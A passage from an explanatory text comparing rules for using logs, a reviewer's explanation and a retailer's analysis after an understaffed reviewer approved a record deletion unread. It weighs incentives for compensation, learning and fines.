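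Under **full protection**, nobody may use the log, the reviewer's account or the retailer's analysis for discipline, fines or lawsuits. The reviewer explains that the queue was too long and the screen unclear. Engineers fix the screen in a day, and the retailer tells other firms about it.

The retailer does not hire anyone, because six more reviewers would be expensive and nobody can force it to hire them. Customers who kept their receipts can still claim under their warranties. Customers without receipts cannot show that the retailer deleted the proof.

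**A mixed rule.** The regulator separates the records and limits what each may be used for.

| Record | Who can see it | What they may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Log of requests, approvals and deletions | Retailer, regulator and affected customers | Compensation, choosing whom to inspect, and penalties for missing or false entries |
| Reviewer's explanation | Retailer's safety team and the custodian | Finding causes |
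| Retailer's analysis | Retailer and the custodian | Finding causes and warning other firms |
| Rotas, complaints and inspectors' tests | Regulator | Fines for poor supervision |

The retailer reports the deletion within three days to qualify for a lower fine. Its customers use the log to get their warranties back. The reviewer keeps the job and explains what happened, and the engineers fix the screen. The regulator sends an inspector because of the approval times, and the inspector's test requests are approved without being read. The rotas show that one person was covering the whole queue, so the regulator fines the retailer for understaffing.

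This outcome depends on several conditions. The reviewer has to trust the safety team not to pass the explanation to a manager, and many pilots doubted such promises even when their protections were strong. Someone has to decide whether approving a request every 18 seconds was an honest response to an impossible queue or a reckless one. The fine, even after the discount for reporting, has to exceed what the retailer saves by employing too few reviewers. Even then, because customers can use the log to win compensation, the retailer has a reason to record only the required fields.
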